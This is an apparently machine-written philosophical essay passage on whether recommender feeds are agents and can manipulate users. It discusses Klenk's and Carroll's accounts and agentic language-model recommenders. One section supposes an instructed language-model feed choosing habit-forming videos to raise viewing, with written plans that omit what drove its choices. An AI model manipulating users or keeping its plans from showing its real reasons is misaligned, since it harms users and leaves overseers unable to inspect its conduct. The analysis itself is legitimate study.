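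Philosophers have also proposed weaker conditions for manipulation. According to Carroll and colleagues, Marcia Baron requires only that a manipulator intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person has for doing so. This definition still requires an aim, but not an intention to deceive or to exploit a weakness.

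Klenk mainly argues against the idea that manipulation must be hidden. One counterexample is Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favors emotional posts and knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still resents the left more after browsing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people who know about an influence and don't assent to it are being coerced, not manipulated. But nobody threatens Marianne or limits her choices, so "coercion" seems the wrong word for her case, and Klenk's argument is the stronger one.

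*Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, Klenk's blog post for Cardiff University, goes further by requiring only that the influence be non-accidental, which could include that of recommender systems. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference" because the earlier term suggested that manipulators are lazy.

Under this weaker requirement, the myopic feed could manipulate people into clicking. It shows a provocative headline because similar headlines got clicks, so the click is not accidental, and its score doesn't depend on whether the headline gives anyone a good reason to click. A lasting change in the user's politics would be accidental in the relevant sense, since the feed would have shown the same headline without it. In the long-horizon feed, such a change might not be accidental.

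However, a weaker condition for manipulation makes the accusation less informative. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children in this sense and suspects that it is often permissible. A feed of cat videos is also selected without concern for the viewer's reasons. An argument that a feed *wrongs* its users needs a further claim about harm or consent.

Carroll and colleagues report that financial market manipulation must be intentional to be illegal in the US, but not in the UK. Applying a rule like the UK's to feeds would let a court judge a feed's influence without deciding whether any software had intentions.

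### Recommenders that engineers build as agents

Some recent recommenders are unusual in that their makers set out to build agents. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes work that turns the recommender itself into a language-model agent with abilities such as planning and memory. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) calls these "agentic recommender systems" and distinguishes them from personal assistants that act only for the user.

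Suppose a platform builds a feed of this kind from a language model trained only to predict text. The model keeps notes on each user, drafts several line-ups for the evening, writes down how the user might react to each, and picks one. This feed is much more of an agent than SlateQ by the criteria of design intent and planning.

Whether a feed counts as an agent is less certain under the criterion of learning from reward. Butlin says that language models trained only to predict text aren't agents, because their outputs don't affect their later inputs during training. But Butlin allows that a system could use such a model to predict how a person will respond, evaluate the possible futures, and choose its actions accordingly. A feed built this way would come close to being an agent by planning rather than by learning from reward. SlateQ, by contrast, learned from later engagement but didn't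 plan, since it had the same form as an ordinary ranker.

Such a feed could also steer people in a way that the tests described so far might miss. In SlateQ, a preference for posts that change users would have to come from training, but a language model can take its objective from an instruction. If told to increase next month's viewing, it might reason that it should choose habit-forming videos, even if training never rewarded that. It might still plan carefully but never try to increase viewing if told instead to choose videos the user will be glad to have watched. To find out why it chose certain videos, researchers would then have to change the instruction as well as the training reward. They could also look for the kind of intent Carroll and colleagues describe in the model's written plans, although those plans might leave out some of what determined the choice.

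Personal assistants are agents in the older sense of acting on someone else's behalf. In that sense, a feed is the company's agent even if it has no goals of its own. Sun expects assistants to take over tasks such as shopping, but content feeds to keep serving people directly, because nobody can enjoy a video for someone else. An assistant could still filter a feed. Abdollahpouri and colleagues likewise treat "What should I watch tonight?" as a poor candidate for delegation, because people often work out what they want by looking at the options.

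### Which disagreements remain

Several disagreements disappear once everyone is talking about the same part of the same feed. A skeptic who says the software only predicts is describing the ranking model, while a critic who says the system learns what keeps people scrolling may be describing the 60-day experiments, so both can be right. They can also agree that the company has goals, that the myopic ranker passes over post B, and that the long-horizon ranker shows it.

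Other disagreements are about facts, which a better definition of agency won't settle. The people in the dispute may not know whether real posts resemble B, how long their effects last, or whether any of the changes that won a 60-day test did so by changing users.

Some disagreements are about the concept of agency itself. Dennett's criterion and the compression test make agency partly relative to the observer, so a user and an engineer can reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. Design intent and learning from reward don't depend on the observer in this way. Shah and Butlin would still differ over how much deliberation matters, though Shah may be interested in which systems will resist our control and Butlin in which ones have goals at all.

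The hardest disagreement to resolve is over whether a system's history affects its agency. Suppose a platform trains a smaller model to imitate the long-horizon ranker, and the copy makes exactly the same recommendations. Butlin would say that the original is an agent and the copy isn't, because the copy only learned to reproduce the answers it was given. Biehl and Virgo would consider only how the copy works now, and might well count it as an agent if they counted the original as one. Observing the feed wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both models recommend the same posts.
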